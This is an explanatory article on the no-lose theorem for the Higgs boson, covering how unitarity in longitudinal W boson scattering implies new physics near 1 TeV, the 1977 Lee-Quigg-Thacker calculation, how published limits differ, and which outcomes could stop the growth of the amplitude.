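# The no-lose theorem for the Higgs boson and theories that fix where their test must occur

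## What the theorem says and the physics needed to follow it

In particle physics, a no-lose theorem is an argument that an experiment reaching a stated energy must discover something new, whichever hypothesis about the new thing is true. The best-known example concerns the Higgs boson, a particle that follows from ideas Peter Higgs and others published in 1964 and that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) discovered in 2012. Before then nobody could be sure the particle existed, but physicists could argue that the LHC, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which beams of protons collide, would find either a Higgs boson or something else doing the same job. Their reason was that the established theory, without either one, stops giving usable predictions at an energy of about 1 TeV.

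The TeV is a unit of energy equal to 1,000 GeV, and a GeV is a billion electronvolts. Physicists also use these units for mass, through E = mc², and a proton's mass is about 1 GeV. The LHC's designers planned for proton collisions at 14 TeV, far above the energy in question, because a proton's energy is shared among the smaller particles inside it. A typical violent collision involves only one of these particles from each proton.

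*New Physics at the LHC* (2008), a workshop report from shortly before the machine started, states the claim carefully. Either a Higgs boson or certain other particles lie within the LHC's reach, or quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, no longer describes nature well at LHC energies. Cho (2007), in a news feature for *Science*, found experimenters just as confident. Harvey Newman of the California Institute of Technology thought it "essentially impossible" that the LHC would see nothing new.

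*A new Higgs effective field theory and the new no-lose theorem* (2021) counts the argument among the most important motivations for the LHC's energy. *The Higgs Boson and its Physics* (2023) goes further, describing the LHC and the SSC, a larger collider that was never completed, as designed to guarantee the discovery of the Higgs boson. That claims slightly more than the argument supports. According to *Strong WW interactions at the LHC*, there was no fundamental reason for a Higgs boson to exist, only for some new physics to appear below 1 TeV.

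### What physicists knew before the LHC ran

The Standard Model is the current theory of the known elementary particles and their forces apart from gravity. Particles called bosons carry these forces. The photon, which has no mass, carries electromagnetism. The W and Z bosons carry the weak force, which causes one kind of radioactive decay. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discovered them in 1983, and their masses are about 86 and 97 times that of the proton. Because they are so heavy, the weak force acts over distances shorter than the width of an atomic nucleus, while electromagnetism acts even between stars.

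Physicists also knew the Fermi constant, G_F = 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻², which measures the strength of the weak force at low energies. Its unit is an inverse energy squared, so it can be converted into an energy, v = (√2 G_F)^(−1/2), or about 246 GeV. Quigg (2007) explains in *Higgs Bosons, Electroweak Symmetry Breaking* that the W boson's mass is then gv/2, where g is the strength with which the W boson acts on other particles, and that the Z boson's mass follows from the W boson's mass and one measured angle. By 2007 experiments had confirmed this theory to about one part in a thousand.

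Physicists did not know why the W and Z bosons have mass. The electroweak theory, the part of the Standard Model that covers electromagnetism and the weak force, derives both forces from a symmetry that allows only massless force carriers. Adding the masses by hand violates the symmetry on which the theory is built. Something must therefore hide the symmetry at everyday energies while leaving it in the underlying laws. Physicists call this electroweak symmetry breaking.

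In the Standard Model, the W and Z bosons acquire mass by interacting with the Higgs field. A field is a quantity with a value at every point in space, and a particle is a ripple in a field. Most fields have their lowest energy when their value is zero, so empty space contains none of them. The Higgs field has its lowest energy at a nonzero value, v, so it fills empty space. Quigg compares its effect on the W and Z bosons to that of a superconductor on the photon, which behaves inside it as if it had a mass. Most of the mass of ordinary matter has a different source. Nearly all of a proton's mass is the energy that confines its quarks, and the quarks' own masses contribute no more than 2%.

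The Higgs field has four components. *Why We Need the Higgs, or Something Like It*, a blog post from the year before the discovery, explains that the W⁺, W⁻ and Z bosons each absorb one, and that ripples in the fourth are the Higgs boson. In a sense, then, physicists had already found three of the components and were searching for the fourth.

There might have been no remainder. Chanowitz (1998), in *Strong WW scattering at the end of the 90's*, goes through the mechanism without assuming a Higgs boson and finds that it works just as well if the absorbed components are composites bound by an unknown strong force. Pions were already a known precedent, since they are light composite particles that arise in almost the same way from the force between quarks.

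The Standard Model did not predict the Higgs boson's mass. Two numbers describe the field's energy. One sets its mass term, and the other, λ, sets how strongly the field acts on itself. The measured value of v fixes only the ratio between them. The square of the Higgs boson's mass is 2λv², so predicting the mass also requires λ, which no earlier experiment had measured. Since v is fixed, a heavier Higgs boson means that the field acts on itself more strongly.

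### Scattering, amplitudes and unitarity

Physicists learn about forces through scattering, in which they send two particles at each other and record what comes out. Quantum theory gives only the probability of each outcome, which is the squared size of a number called the amplitude. When a process can happen in several ways, physicists add the amplitudes for all of them before squaring. Amplitudes can have opposite signs, so two large ones may cancel and leave a small probability.

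Physicists measured the effect of this cancellation at the LEP collider, which ran at CERN before the LHC. LEP collided electrons with their antiparticles to produce pairs of W bosons. Three main contributions enter the calculation of the production rate, and each grows with energy. When all three are included, the growth largely cancels and the prediction agrees with LEP's measurements. If one is left out, the predicted rate climbs steeply with energy and disagrees with the data.

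Unitarity is the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. This limits the size of every amplitude, so a calculated amplitude that keeps growing with energy must eventually reach the limit.

Most calculations in particle physics use perturbation theory. Physicists start with particles that do not interact, then add the effects of the force as a series of corrections, beginning with the simplest and expecting each to be much smaller than the one before. The first few corrections are enough while the force is weak, but if it becomes strong, later corrections are as large as earlier ones and the first few no longer approximate the correct result.

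The last idea needed is polarisation, the direction in which a wave oscillates. A light wave travelling north can oscillate east to west or up and down, but not along its own path. Light has only these two options because a massless particle always moves at the speed of light, so nobody can catch up with it and see it at rest. A massive particle can be at rest, and then it has no direction of motion to distinguish one axis from the others, so it must be able to oscillate along all three. When it moves, it can therefore also oscillate along its path. This is called the longitudinal state, and a W boson has it only because it has mass.

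The W boson gained its longitudinal state by absorbing a component of the Higgs field (or of whatever plays that part). Colliding longitudinal W bosons is therefore the most direct way to study what gives them mass. In a theory with only the known force carriers and no Higgs boson, the amplitude for two longitudinal W bosons to scatter grows with the square of the energy, and a calculation published in 1977 found that this theory fails near 1 TeV. A Higgs boson adds a contribution of the opposite sign, which stops the growth before that point if the boson is light enough.

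The probability above 100% that popular accounts describe is a result of the calculation, and no real probability would exceed 100%. *Physics searches at the LHC* (2009) stresses that the underlying theory respects unitarity even without a Higgs boson, and that the corrections perturbation theory treats as small become large enough to keep the amplitude within the limit unitarity sets. Perturbation theory fails because the weak force becomes strong. Theorists could not predict precisely how W bosons would then behave, but they expected the difference from the Standard Model to be large enough for the LHC to detect.

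In the theorem, "something new" includes both new particles and familiar forces behaving in unfamiliar ways. Published figures for the limit range from about 800 GeV to about 3 TeV, and "about 1 TeV" is a fair shorthand for them. They differ partly because some limit the mass of the Higgs boson, while others limit the energy by which anything new must appear. Physicists also disagree about how large an amplitude must be to count as a failure.

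### Two definitions of a no-lose theorem

Wulzer (2015), in *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs*, defines a no-lose theorem as a theoretical argument, based only on experimentally established facts, that guarantees a future discovery once experimental conditions are favourable enough. In his examples, that means a high enough collision energy. For the Higgs, the established facts are the masses of the W and Z bosons and the way these bosons interact. The argument does not assume that a Higgs boson exists, so the guarantee would hold even if every theory of what gives the W boson its mass were wrong.

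Other physicists use "no-lose theorem" more loosely. *A No-Lose Theorem for Higgs Searches at a Future Linear Collider* shows that a proposed electron collider would detect a Higgs signal however the Higgs bosons decay, assuming perturbation theory stays valid up to about 10¹⁶ GeV. The "new no-lose theorem" of 2021 applies only if measurements first show that the Higgs boson's interactions differ from the Standard Model's. Both arguments guarantee a discovery if their conditions hold, but nobody has established that they do, so neither is a no-lose theorem by Wulzer's definition.

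Michael Chanowitz, a theorist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used the term differently. In *What if there is no Higgs boson?*, Chanowitz (2011) states the theorem as a property of an accelerator: one with enough energy and a high enough collision rate to detect strong WW scattering can reveal how particles get their mass, whether or not the scattering occurs. Strong WW scattering is the enhanced scattering of longitudinal W bosons expected above 1 TeV if no light Higgs boson or similar particle suppresses it. If it is observed, the particles responsible for mass are heavier than 1 TeV and interact strongly. If it is shown to be absent, there are one or more Higgs bosons below 1 TeV.

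Wulzer's theorem guarantees a discovery, while Chanowitz's guarantees only that physicists will learn whether strong WW scattering occurs. The difference matters if a light Higgs boson exists but decays in ways that the detectors miss. Physicists considered this a real possibility. Chanowitz's 1998 lecture cites work by Gunion, Haber and Moroi, who found "blind spots" in one extension of the Standard Model where neither LEP nor the LHC could discover any of the Higgs bosons. A working group in *From the LHC to Future Colliders* (2009) likewise treated a hidden Higgs boson as one of two explanations to consider if the early LHC data showed no candidate. In such a case the new particle exists below the limit, as Wulzer's theorem requires, but physicists cannot discover it yet, and they may need cleaner collisions rather than higher energy to do so. Under Chanowitz's version, the LHC still confirms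 that strong WW scattering is absent, so physicists know to search harder below 1 TeV.

Chanowitz's version requires more of the experiment. Failing to see strong WW scattering is informative only if the detector could have seen it, so the machine must be able to exclude the signal as well as observe it. Chanowitz ranked this among the hardest tasks the LHC faced. The answer also establishes where the new physics lies more firmly than what it is. He allowed for a case he called "none of the above", in which mass arises in some way other than the Higgs mechanism. He expected strong WW scattering in that case too, and thought the case would be very hard to distinguish from a new strong force.

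### Fixing where a verdict must come

Both definitions require a property that is easy to confuse with two more familiar virtues of a scientific theory, that it can be tested and that it predicts particular values.

A theory is testable if some observation could count against it. The Standard Model with a Higgs boson easily meets this standard. Quigg notes that once one assumes a mass for the boson, it is simple to compute how often it decays into each kind of particle, so experimenters know what to look for at every mass. But a search that fails at one mass rules out only that mass. If the Higgs boson could have been arbitrarily heavy, its supporters could have responded to each failed search by raising the expected mass, even though each search would have been a proper test.

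Predicting a specific value is a stronger achievement than guaranteeing a discovery below some energy. Well before 1983, physicists had a rather precise estimate of the W boson's mass, based on a specific theory and neutrino experiments. Wulzer (2019) points out in *Behind the Standard Model* that this estimate had nothing to do with the no-lose theorem that also applied to the W boson. That theorem came from Enrico Fermi's older theory of the weak force, which breaks down at high energy much as the theory without a Higgs boson does. The theorem guaranteed something new below roughly 3 TeV. If the W boson had failed to appear near 80 GeV, the specific theory would have been wrong, but the guarantee would still have held, and physicists would have built larger machines to find whatever took the W boson's place.

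Most physicists expected the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, to be much lighter than it is, and several colliders searched for it without finding it. According to Wulzer, physicists never considered giving up, because a no-lose theorem of the same kind required the top quark, or something in its role, to appear below the same 3 TeV. It was eventually found with a mass of about 173 GeV.

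Some theories imply that experiments must reach a verdict by the time a measurable quantity reaches a certain value. We can call that value the theory's test scale. For the Higgs boson, it is an energy of about 1 TeV. This is an upper limit, not a best guess. The W boson, for example, was found at a small fraction of its own limit. The Standard Model did not predict the Higgs boson's mass, so a theory can have a test scale without predicting a particle's mass.

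A test scale changes what physicists can conclude from a failed search. Chanowitz (2004) observes in *The No-Higgs Signal* that in most searches for new physics, finding nothing at one energy sends physicists on to a higher one, and there is no energy at which they must stop. Here, the confirmed absence of strong WW scattering would have sent them back to search below 1 TeV. Cho reported that if the LHC had searched both regions with enough sensitivity and found nothing in either, physicists would have had to doubt quantum mechanics and special relativity.

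## Calculating the energy at which the theory without a Higgs boson fails

In early 1977, the theorists Lee, Quigg and Thacker calculated the figure of about 1 TeV at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Nobody had yet seen a W or Z boson, and no experiment had constrained the Higgs boson's mass. They announced the result in a short letter, *The Strength of Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* (1977), and gave the full derivation a month later in *Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* (1977).

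Other physicists had suspected something similar. Steven Weinberg, a founder of the electroweak theory, regarded G_F^(−1/2), or about 300 GeV, as a natural energy scale for the weak force. In a 1976 preprint, Martinus Veltman calculated how a heavy Higgs boson would shift other measurable quantities. According to Lee and colleagues, he concluded that perturbation theory might well break down if the boson's mass exceeded roughly 300 GeV. In *Second threshold in weak interactions* (1977), Veltman argued that new physics must enter below 300 to 600 GeV, but left open whether it would be the Higgs boson or some other system that perturbation theory cannot describe.

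G_F^(−1/2) gives only the order of magnitude of the energy, because it omits numerical factors such as 8π. Lee, Quigg and Thacker obtained those factors by fully calculating a single process, the scattering of longitudinal W bosons.

### How the growth with energy cancels

The calculation is for a collision in which a W⁺ and a W⁻ scatter and a W⁺ and a W⁻ come out. The amplitude depends on s, the square of the total energy, and t, which depends on the scattering angle θ. At high energy, t ranges from 0, when the particles go straight on, to −s, when they bounce straight back.

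Each way the process can happen corresponds to a diagram, and a set of rules turns each diagram into an amplitude. In the first approximation, called tree level, there are seven diagrams. In one, all four W bosons meet at a point. Four others involve a photon or a Z boson, which either passes between the W bosons or forms when they annihilate and then turns into a new pair of W bosons. The last two have a Higgs boson in place of the photon or Z boson.

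Every incoming or outgoing W boson contributes a factor for its polarisation. For the two polarisations that light also has, this factor stays the same size at all energies. For a longitudinal W boson it grows as E/M_W, the boson's energy divided by its mass, because relativity mixes an oscillation along the direction of motion with time, and does so more strongly at higher speed. Four longitudinal W bosons therefore contribute four such factors, and a single diagram can grow as the fourth power of energy. Lee and colleagues write the contribution of each diagram as

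A(q/M_W)⁴ + B(q/M_W)² + C

where q is the momentum of each W boson and A, B and C are numbers that differ from one diagram to the next. For a collision with a total energy of 1 TeV, q/M_W is about 6. The first term then carries a factor of about 1,400 and the second a factor of about 38.

The A terms add up to zero even without the Higgs boson. Electroweak symmetry makes the strength with which four W bosons meet at a point equal to the sum of the squares of the strengths with which W bosons emit photons and Z bosons. Given this relation, the signs of the diagrams make the fourth powers cancel. Physicists call this a gauge cancellation, after the type of symmetry responsible. If W bosons interacted with photons or Z bosons even slightly differently, some of the fourth-power growth would remain and the theory would fail at a lower energy.

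Part of the second-power growth cancels in the same way. If there is no Higgs boson, what remains at energies far above the W boson's mass is

(s + t)/v² = G_F s(1 + cos θ)/√2

The mass of the W boson and the strength g of its interactions cancel, so this expression depends only on v, or equivalently on the Fermi constant, which physicists knew from the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. This is why the calculation was possible six years before CERN discovered the W boson. Lee and colleagues drew their graphs for a W boson mass of 60 GeV. The actual mass turned out to be about 80 GeV, which did not change their limit.

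The two diagrams with a Higgs boson of mass M_H contribute

−(1/v²) [s²/(s − M_H²) + t²/(t − M_H²)]

Adding this to the remainder above gives

−(M_H²/v²) [s/(s − M_H²) + t/(t − M_H²)]

At energies far above the Higgs boson's mass, both fractions in the bracket approach one and the amplitude levels off at −2M_H²/v². At energies far below that mass, the expression reduces to (s + t)/v², the same as without a Higgs boson. The boson therefore stops the growth only at energies from about its own mass upwards. If the boson is heavier, the amplitude grows up to a higher energy and levels off at a larger magnitude.

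Lee and colleagues state in their letter that the cancellation is complete only if the Higgs boson interacts with W bosons exactly as strongly as the Standard Model requires. A particle with a weaker interaction would remove only part of the growth.

### The equivalence theorem

The calculation above is laborious and easy to get wrong because it involves large terms that almost entirely cancel. Lee and colleagues noticed that the amplitudes left after this cancellation were identical to those of a much simpler theory, which contains only the four components of the Higgs field and no W or Z bosons. Three of the components are the Goldstone bosons, which the W⁺, W⁻ and Z bosons absorb in the full theory, and the fourth is the Higgs boson.

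This follows from the equivalence theorem. At energies far above the W boson's mass, the amplitude for scattering longitudinal W and Z bosons equals the amplitude for scattering the components they absorbed, apart from a known phase factor that does not affect probabilities. Lee and colleagues credit the theorem to Cornwall, Levin and Tiktopoulos, who published it in 1974, and give their own proof in an appendix.

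The proof has two steps. First, the quantity that describes a longitudinal W boson's oscillation is almost equal to the boson's energy and momentum divided by its mass, and the difference shrinks in proportion to M_W/E. Second, the W field and the Goldstone field are partly redundant descriptions of the same thing, and physicists remove the redundancy by imposing an equation that links them. One such equation sets the part of the W field that lies along its energy and momentum equal to M_W times the Goldstone field. Dividing by M_W then leaves the Goldstone field plus a remainder that becomes negligible at high energy.

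There is also a physical reason to expect this. At very high energy a W boson's mass hardly matters, so it should behave like a massless particle, which has no third, longitudinal state. The W boson's longitudinal state then has to behave like the separate particle that the W boson absorbed.

In the simpler theory, the same scattering process has three diagrams instead of seven. None of the particles has a polarisation, so there are no factors that grow with energy to cancel. In one diagram the four particles meet at a point, with an amplitude of −4λ, where λ is the strength of the Higgs field's interaction with itself. In the other two they exchange a Higgs boson, and the amplitudes of these diagrams approach zero as the energy rises. Since M_H² = 2λv², the constant −4λ equals the −2M_H²/v² that remained after the cancellations in the full theory. The limit on the Higgs boson's mass is therefore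 a limit on λ.

The substitution is accurate enough for this purpose. Lee and colleagues give its error as M_W/√s, which is 8% at 1 TeV. Reina (2012), in the *TASI 2011* lectures, gives it as the square of that ratio, which is under 1% at the same energy. Both estimates are much smaller than the differences that other choices cause between published limits.

### How large an amplitude can be

To turn a growing amplitude into a limit, physicists need to know how large an amplitude unitarity allows. They first split it into partial waves, each of which covers collisions with one value of angular momentum, J = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Angular momentum does not change in a collision, so particles that start with J = 0 also end with J = 0. Probability cannot move from one partial wave to another, and unitarity must hold in each one separately. The split has the form

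T = 16π Σ (2J + 1) a_J P_J(cos θ)

where T is the full amplitude, a_J is the size of each partial wave, and P_J is a standard function that describes how the wave varies with angle. The J = 0 wave does not vary with angle at all, so a_0 is simply the average of T over all directions, divided by 16π.

The limit on a_J comes from calculating the total amount of scattering in two ways, as Dawson (2008), in *Introduction to Electroweak Symmetry Breaking*, does step by step. The first way is to square the amplitude and add up all directions, which gives a sum of |a_J|² terms. The second way uses the optical theorem. Particles that scatter must be missing from the beam that goes straight on, so the amplitude for going straight on, or more exactly its imaginary part, also gives the total. Setting the two equal for each partial wave gives

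|a_J|² = Im a_J

Amplitudes are complex numbers, so one can plot them on a plane with the real part on the horizontal axis and the imaginary part on the vertical axis. The equation describes a circle of radius ½ whose lowest point is at zero. If the W bosons can also turn into other particles, the amplitude lies inside the circle. In both cases the size of a_J is at most 1 and its real part is between −½ and ½.

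A tree-level amplitude is a real number, however, and zero is the only real number on or inside this circle. Any nonzero tree-level amplitude therefore violates unitarity at least slightly, and later corrections have to move it back onto the circle. The distance to the circle is the minimum size of those corrections. If the tree-level value of a_J is 0.1, they must be at least about 10% of it. This minimum rises to 41% at 0.5 and 62% at 1.

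The calculation therefore gets steadily less accurate as the energy rises, rather than failing at one particular energy, and physicists have to decide when it is too inaccurate to use. Lee, Quigg and Thacker set the limit where the size of a_J reaches 1. Dawson and Reina use a stricter limit, where the real part of a_J reaches ½.

### The limit on the Higgs boson's mass

Far above the Higgs boson's mass, T is −2M_H²/v² in every direction. Dividing by 16π gives a J = 0 wave of size M_H²/(8πv²), which is the same as G_F M_H²/(4π√2). Requiring this to be at most 1 gives

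M_H² ≤ 4π√2/G_F

The numerator is 17.8 and G_F is 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻², so the right-hand side is about 1.52 million GeV². Its square root is 1.23 TeV. In terms of the field's self-interaction, the condition is λ ≤ 4π.

Lee and colleagues improved the limit by considering other pairs of particles. A pair of W bosons can also turn into two Z bosons or two Higgs bosons, and quantum theory allows the colliding particles to be in a mixture of such states. Unitarity must hold for every mixture, so the strictest limit comes from the mixture that scatters most strongly. W, Z and Higgs bosons, photons, electrons and neutrinos form 39 electrically neutral pairs, counting each polarisation separately. Lee and colleagues showed that 35 of these pairs scatter only weakly at all relevant energies. Electrons, for example, interact with the Higgs boson in proportion to their mass, which is tiny.

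The remaining four pairs are two longitudinal W bosons, two longitudinal Z bosons, two Higgs bosons, and a Higgs boson with a longitudinal Z boson. If the amplitude for W⁺W⁻ → W⁺W⁻ is set to 1, the last pair scatters only into itself, with an amplitude of ½. The other three can turn into one another. ZZ → ZZ and HH → HH each have an amplitude of ¾, ZZ → HH has ¼, and W⁺W⁻ turns into either ZZ or HH with an amplitude of 1/√8. In the mixture 2W⁺W⁻ + ZZ + HH, these contributions add up to 3/2.

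This simple result reflects a symmetry among the four components of the Higgs field, which behave identically at energies far above the Higgs boson's mass. The mixture that treats all four equally has an amplitude of 3/2, and every other independent mixture has an amplitude of ½.

Because the amplitude is half as large again, the limit on M_H² falls by a third:

M_H² ≤ 8π√2/(3G_F)

This is just over 1 million GeV², so the Higgs boson's mass must be below about 1.0 TeV for the calculation to remain usable.

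Such figures depend on the details of the calculation. Dicus and Mathur published a limit of 1 TeV in 1973, using only the scattering of two Z bosons. When Lee and colleagues repeated that calculation in their paper, they obtained 1.4 TeV because they included a factor of two to account for the two Z bosons being identical.

The Higgs boson's lifetime gives a second sign that something changes near 1 TeV. A particle that decays quickly has a spread in its mass, called its width. A heavy Higgs boson decays into pairs of W or Z bosons, and its width grows roughly as the cube of its mass. According to the formulas in the 1977 papers, the width passes 100 GeV when the mass is about 600 GeV, and is nearly half the mass at 1 TeV. Lee and colleagues call such an object "an ephemeron", since it would decay almost as soon as it formed. It would appear in the data as a wide bump, which is much harder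 to recognise as a particle.

### The limit if there is no Higgs boson

All of this assumes that a Higgs boson exists. The no-lose theorem also needs a limit for the case in which it does not, and the formula for that case is already at hand. Without a Higgs boson the amplitude is (s + t)/v². Averaging it over all directions gives s/(2v²), and dividing by 16π gives

a_0 = s/(32πv²)

A mixture again gives a stricter limit. The combination 2W⁺W⁻ + ZZ of W and Z pairs scatters twice as strongly, with a_0 = s/(16πv²). If the real part of a_0 may not exceed ½, the limit is s = 8πv², or an energy of 1.23 TeV. If the magnitude of a_0 may not exceed 1, the limit is s = 16πv², or 1.75 TeV.

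The circle described above shows how the calculation gets worse as the energy rises. At 500 GeV the amplitude is about 0.08, and corrections of 8% would be enough to satisfy unitarity. At 1 TeV it is about 0.33, and the corrections must be at least 30%. At 10 TeV the formula gives 33, although no amplitude can be larger than 1.

In the previous calculation, 1.23 TeV was a limit on the Higgs boson's mass, derived from W bosons alone and the looser condition. Here it is a limit on the collision energy, derived from the best mixture and the stricter condition. Both limits equal √(8π)v only because the factors of two happen to match. Physicists do not always use the same condition for both limits. Logan (2011), in *LHC Phenomenology*, gives 1.2 TeV for the energy, which corresponds to the stricter condition, and 1.0 TeV for the mass, which corresponds to the looser one.

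The two limits together cover every case. If a Higgs boson exists well below 1 TeV, the weak force can remain weak and there is a particle to find. If the boson is heavier or does not exist, W bosons must begin to interact strongly at energies of about 1 TeV or somewhat more. Lee, Quigg and Thacker drew this conclusion cautiously in 1977, writing that they found it "appealing to believe" that new phenomena would appear at energies not much larger than 1 TeV. By 2011 Logan was calling it a "bulletproof argument".

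The mathematics stayed the same in between, but the evidence for its premises grew stronger. In 1977 the W and Z bosons were still hypothetical. Lee and colleagues considered the possibility that these bosons did not exist, in which case the weak force would become strong above about 300 GeV, as Fermi's older theory implied. They also considered the possibility that the bosons existed but did not interact as electroweak symmetry requires. The gauge cancellation would then fail, and the bosons would have to interact strongly with one another at very high energies. Experiments ruled out the first possibility in 1983. LEP's measurements of W boson pairs later tested the cancellations directly and left little room for the second. Wulzer's definition of a no-lose theorem requires the argument to rest on established facts, which it did only after these measurements.

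### Why published figures differ

Most of the differences between published limits come from the condition applied to the partial wave and from whether the calculation uses W bosons alone or the best mixture of pairs.

| Condition | Pairs considered | Limit on the Higgs boson's mass | Limit on the energy with no Higgs boson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a₀ at most 1 | W⁺W⁻ only | 1.23 TeV | 2.5 TeV |
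| Size of a₀ at most 1 | Best mixture | 1.0 TeV | 1.75 TeV |
| Real part of a₀ at most ½ | W⁺W⁻ only | 870 GeV | 1.75 TeV |
| Real part of a₀ at most ½ | Best mixture | 710 GeV | 1.2 TeV |
| Rough estimate, 4πv | None | – | 3.1 TeV |

The first two rows give Lee, Quigg and Thacker's limits. Reina derives all four figures in the third and fourth rows, and Dawson derives the two in the third. Their printed numbers for the third row differ slightly because Reina rounds 1.75 TeV to 1.8 TeV and Dawson gives 1.7 TeV.

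The last row gives the energy at which the whole method stops working, 4πv, while the other rows give energies at which the first approximation becomes poor. In the theory without a Higgs boson, each round of corrections is roughly s/(4πv)² times the size of the one before. When the energy reaches 4πv, this factor is one, and adding further corrections no longer improves the result. Wulzer's limit of roughly 3 TeV for the W boson is about the same size.

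The definition of v can also cause confusion. *Physics searches at the LHC* defines it as 174 GeV, a factor of √2 smaller than the more common 246 GeV. The physics is the same, but combining a formula that uses one convention with a value from the other will give the wrong energy.

These differences mean that the no-lose "theorem" does not give an exact boundary, as a mathematical theorem would. The growth of the amplitude at tree level and the circle that unitarity imposes are both exact, but the point at which an approximation becomes unacceptable is a matter of judgement. Physicists have proved that the calculation must fail and roughly where, but not that it fails at 1.2 TeV and still works at 1.1 TeV.

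The published limits on the Higgs boson's mass differ by a factor of 1.7, and those on the energy at which the theory without a Higgs boson fails differ by a factor of about 2.5. The spread is this small because the amplitude grows with the square of the energy, so doubling the tolerated amplitude raises the energy limit by only about 40%. Raising the limit to 10 TeV would require claiming that corrections cancel more than 98% of the first approximation and that the force is still weak, which would contradict what physicists mean by a weak force.

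The spread matters for experimental design. A collider that could study W boson collisions only up to 1.2 TeV would satisfy the strictest row of the table, but a physicist who preferred a looser limit could reasonably argue that nothing had to be visible yet. To support a guarantee, a collider must also reach the higher energies in the table or be sensitive enough to detect the growth before it reaches the limit.

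### What fails at the limit

No real probability exceeds 100% at these energies, even without a Higgs boson, so a tree-level amplitude above the limit means only that the corrections to it have become large. Lee and colleagues wrote in 1977 that when tree-level diagrams violate the limit, "higher-order diagrams will come to the rescue", but nobody knows how to add them all up.

The same applies to the mass limit of 870 GeV. Dawson warns that a heavier Higgs boson could exist, but perturbation theory would not be valid if it did. A discovery at 900 GeV would have shown that the Higgs field acts on itself so strongly that physicists needed other methods to calculate its behaviour.

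An amplitude can grow at first and still respect unitarity, for example if the tree-level value a is replaced with a/(1 − ia), where i is the square root of −1. When a is small, this changes almost nothing. As a increases, the new amplitude stays on the circle and moves towards its highest point, where its size is exactly 1. When a is large, W bosons would therefore scatter about as strongly as unitarity permits.

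This formula is one of many that agree with the tree-level result at low energy and obey unitarity at high energy. Others predict a new heavy particle, which would appear as a peak at some energy. Unitarity therefore guarantees a departure from the weak-force calculation but is not enough to determine its form.

Lee and colleagues studied what happens to the Higgs boson as its mass increases, using a method developed for the force between protons and neutrons, which is also too strong for perturbation theory. They found that the boson's width grew until it was comparable to its mass, and the boson gradually stopped behaving like a distinct particle. They also looked for a new, lighter particle made of strongly interacting W and Z bosons, which might have looked like an ordinary Higgs boson at low energies, but found no sign of one. They did not rule out such a particle, however, and described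 their work as rudimentary because the method is reliable only at energies too low to produce additional W bosons and becomes unreliable for very strong forces.

If the Higgs boson is light, the tree-level calculation remains good at every energy an experiment could reach. Some amplitudes still grow with the logarithm of the energy, but Lee and colleagues ignored this growth because it would reach the unitarity limit only at around M_W e^(1/α), where α is about 1/137 and measures the strength of electromagnetism. That energy is the W boson's mass multiplied by a number with about 60 digits. With a light Higgs boson, this argument therefore gives no second energy at which W boson scattering must reveal something new.

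## Listing the possible outcomes and checking that the collider can detect each

The calculation fails near 1 TeV unless something new prevents it. To show that a discovery is guaranteed, physicists also have to check that every way of avoiding the failure involves something new, and that their collider could detect it. The second check is harder because it depends on rare events, imperfect detectors and how an unknown particle might decay.

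### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity still hold at TeV energies. Quantum mechanics provides unitarity, which limits the WW scattering amplitude. Relativity makes the polarisation factor of a longitudinal W boson grow with energy, which drives the amplitude towards that limit. If either theory broke down, physicists would have no firm reason to expect a Higgs boson or strong WW scattering.

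The no-lose theorem also assumes that W and Z bosons interact as measured at lower energies. Chanowitz calls the formulas for the growing amplitudes low-energy theorems, because they hold at energies well below the mass of the new particles, whatever those particles are. For two W bosons that turn into two Z bosons, the amplitude is s/(ρv²). Here ρ depends on the ratio of the W and Z masses, and experiments had found it to be very close to 1.

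These theorems have two independent derivations. The first starts from the symmetries of the Higgs mechanism and requires no knowledge of the force behind it. Steven Weinberg used the same method for pions in 1966, before anyone had written down the theory of the force between quarks. The second sums the diagrams described above, leaving out those with a Higgs boson. Chanowitz points out that this derivation works even if the Higgs mechanism is wrong, as long as whatever stops the growth is too heavy to affect low-energy collisions. An error in the measured interactions would only make the theory fail sooner.

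The remaining assumption is that no other light particle changes the sum. *Strong WW interactions at the LHC* predicts strong scattering only if the physics behind the W boson's mass contains no other light particles. Chanowitz notes that such particles might or might not alter the low-energy theorems. But a light particle that stops the growth is what the experiment is meant to find, and a light Higgs boson is the standard example. If the assumption fails, there is a new particle to discover, provided the detectors can register it.

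In 2010 a few theorists disputed that the growing amplitude required new particles. They claimed that the theory without a Higgs boson might remain complete at all energies, and that they could predict high-energy W boson scattering by solving its equations as classical field equations. Rychkov (2011), in *EWSB Theory on the Eve of Higgs Boson Exclusion/Discovery*, classed the proposal among the field's "heresies". He objected that nobody had yet used the method to calculate W boson scattering at, say, 10 TeV, and that it left open what would happen at the energies the LHC could study. Most theorists were deeply sceptical. Even if the proposal was right, the amplitude would still grow until W bosons scattered strongly, so the LHC would have had a new phenomenon to observe without a new particle.

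### What could stop the growth

The simplest possibility is a single Higgs boson with a mass well below 1 TeV. Two W bosons can produce it at about the energy at which it stops the growth of W boson scattering.

Several Higgs bosons could cancel the growth together. Each would interact with W bosons more weakly than the single boson of the Standard Model and would cancel only part of the growth. According to Chanowitz, the relevant mass is then the square root of the average squared mass, with each boson weighted by how much its field contributes to the W boson's mass. Two bosons with equal shares and masses of 100 and 985 GeV, for example, have an average of 700 GeV. One of them can therefore be heavier than the limit for a single boson, but the lightest boson with a share cannot be heavier than the average. A boson with half the share is harder to detect, because it appears only half as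 often in collisions of W bosons.

A light boson might also be a composite particle held together by a new strong force. Lee, Quigg and Thacker had allowed for a composite particle in 1977. In the models that Rychkov reviews, the boson is light for much the same reason as the pion. Theorists usually expected a mass below 200 GeV, although values up to 300 GeV were possible. Its interactions would differ from those of the Standard Model's Higgs boson by 10 to 20%, and in most cases would be weaker.

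That difference would leave some of the growth. If the boson interacts with W bosons 10% too weakly, it cancels only 81% of the growth, because the interaction enters each diagram twice. The remaining 19% reaches the stricter unitarity limit at about 2.8 TeV instead of 1.23 TeV. Finding such a boson would give physicists a new upper limit on the energy at which something else must appear. Chanowitz nevertheless counts a light composite boson as a case of weak symmetry breaking, because it keeps W boson scattering weak near 1 TeV.

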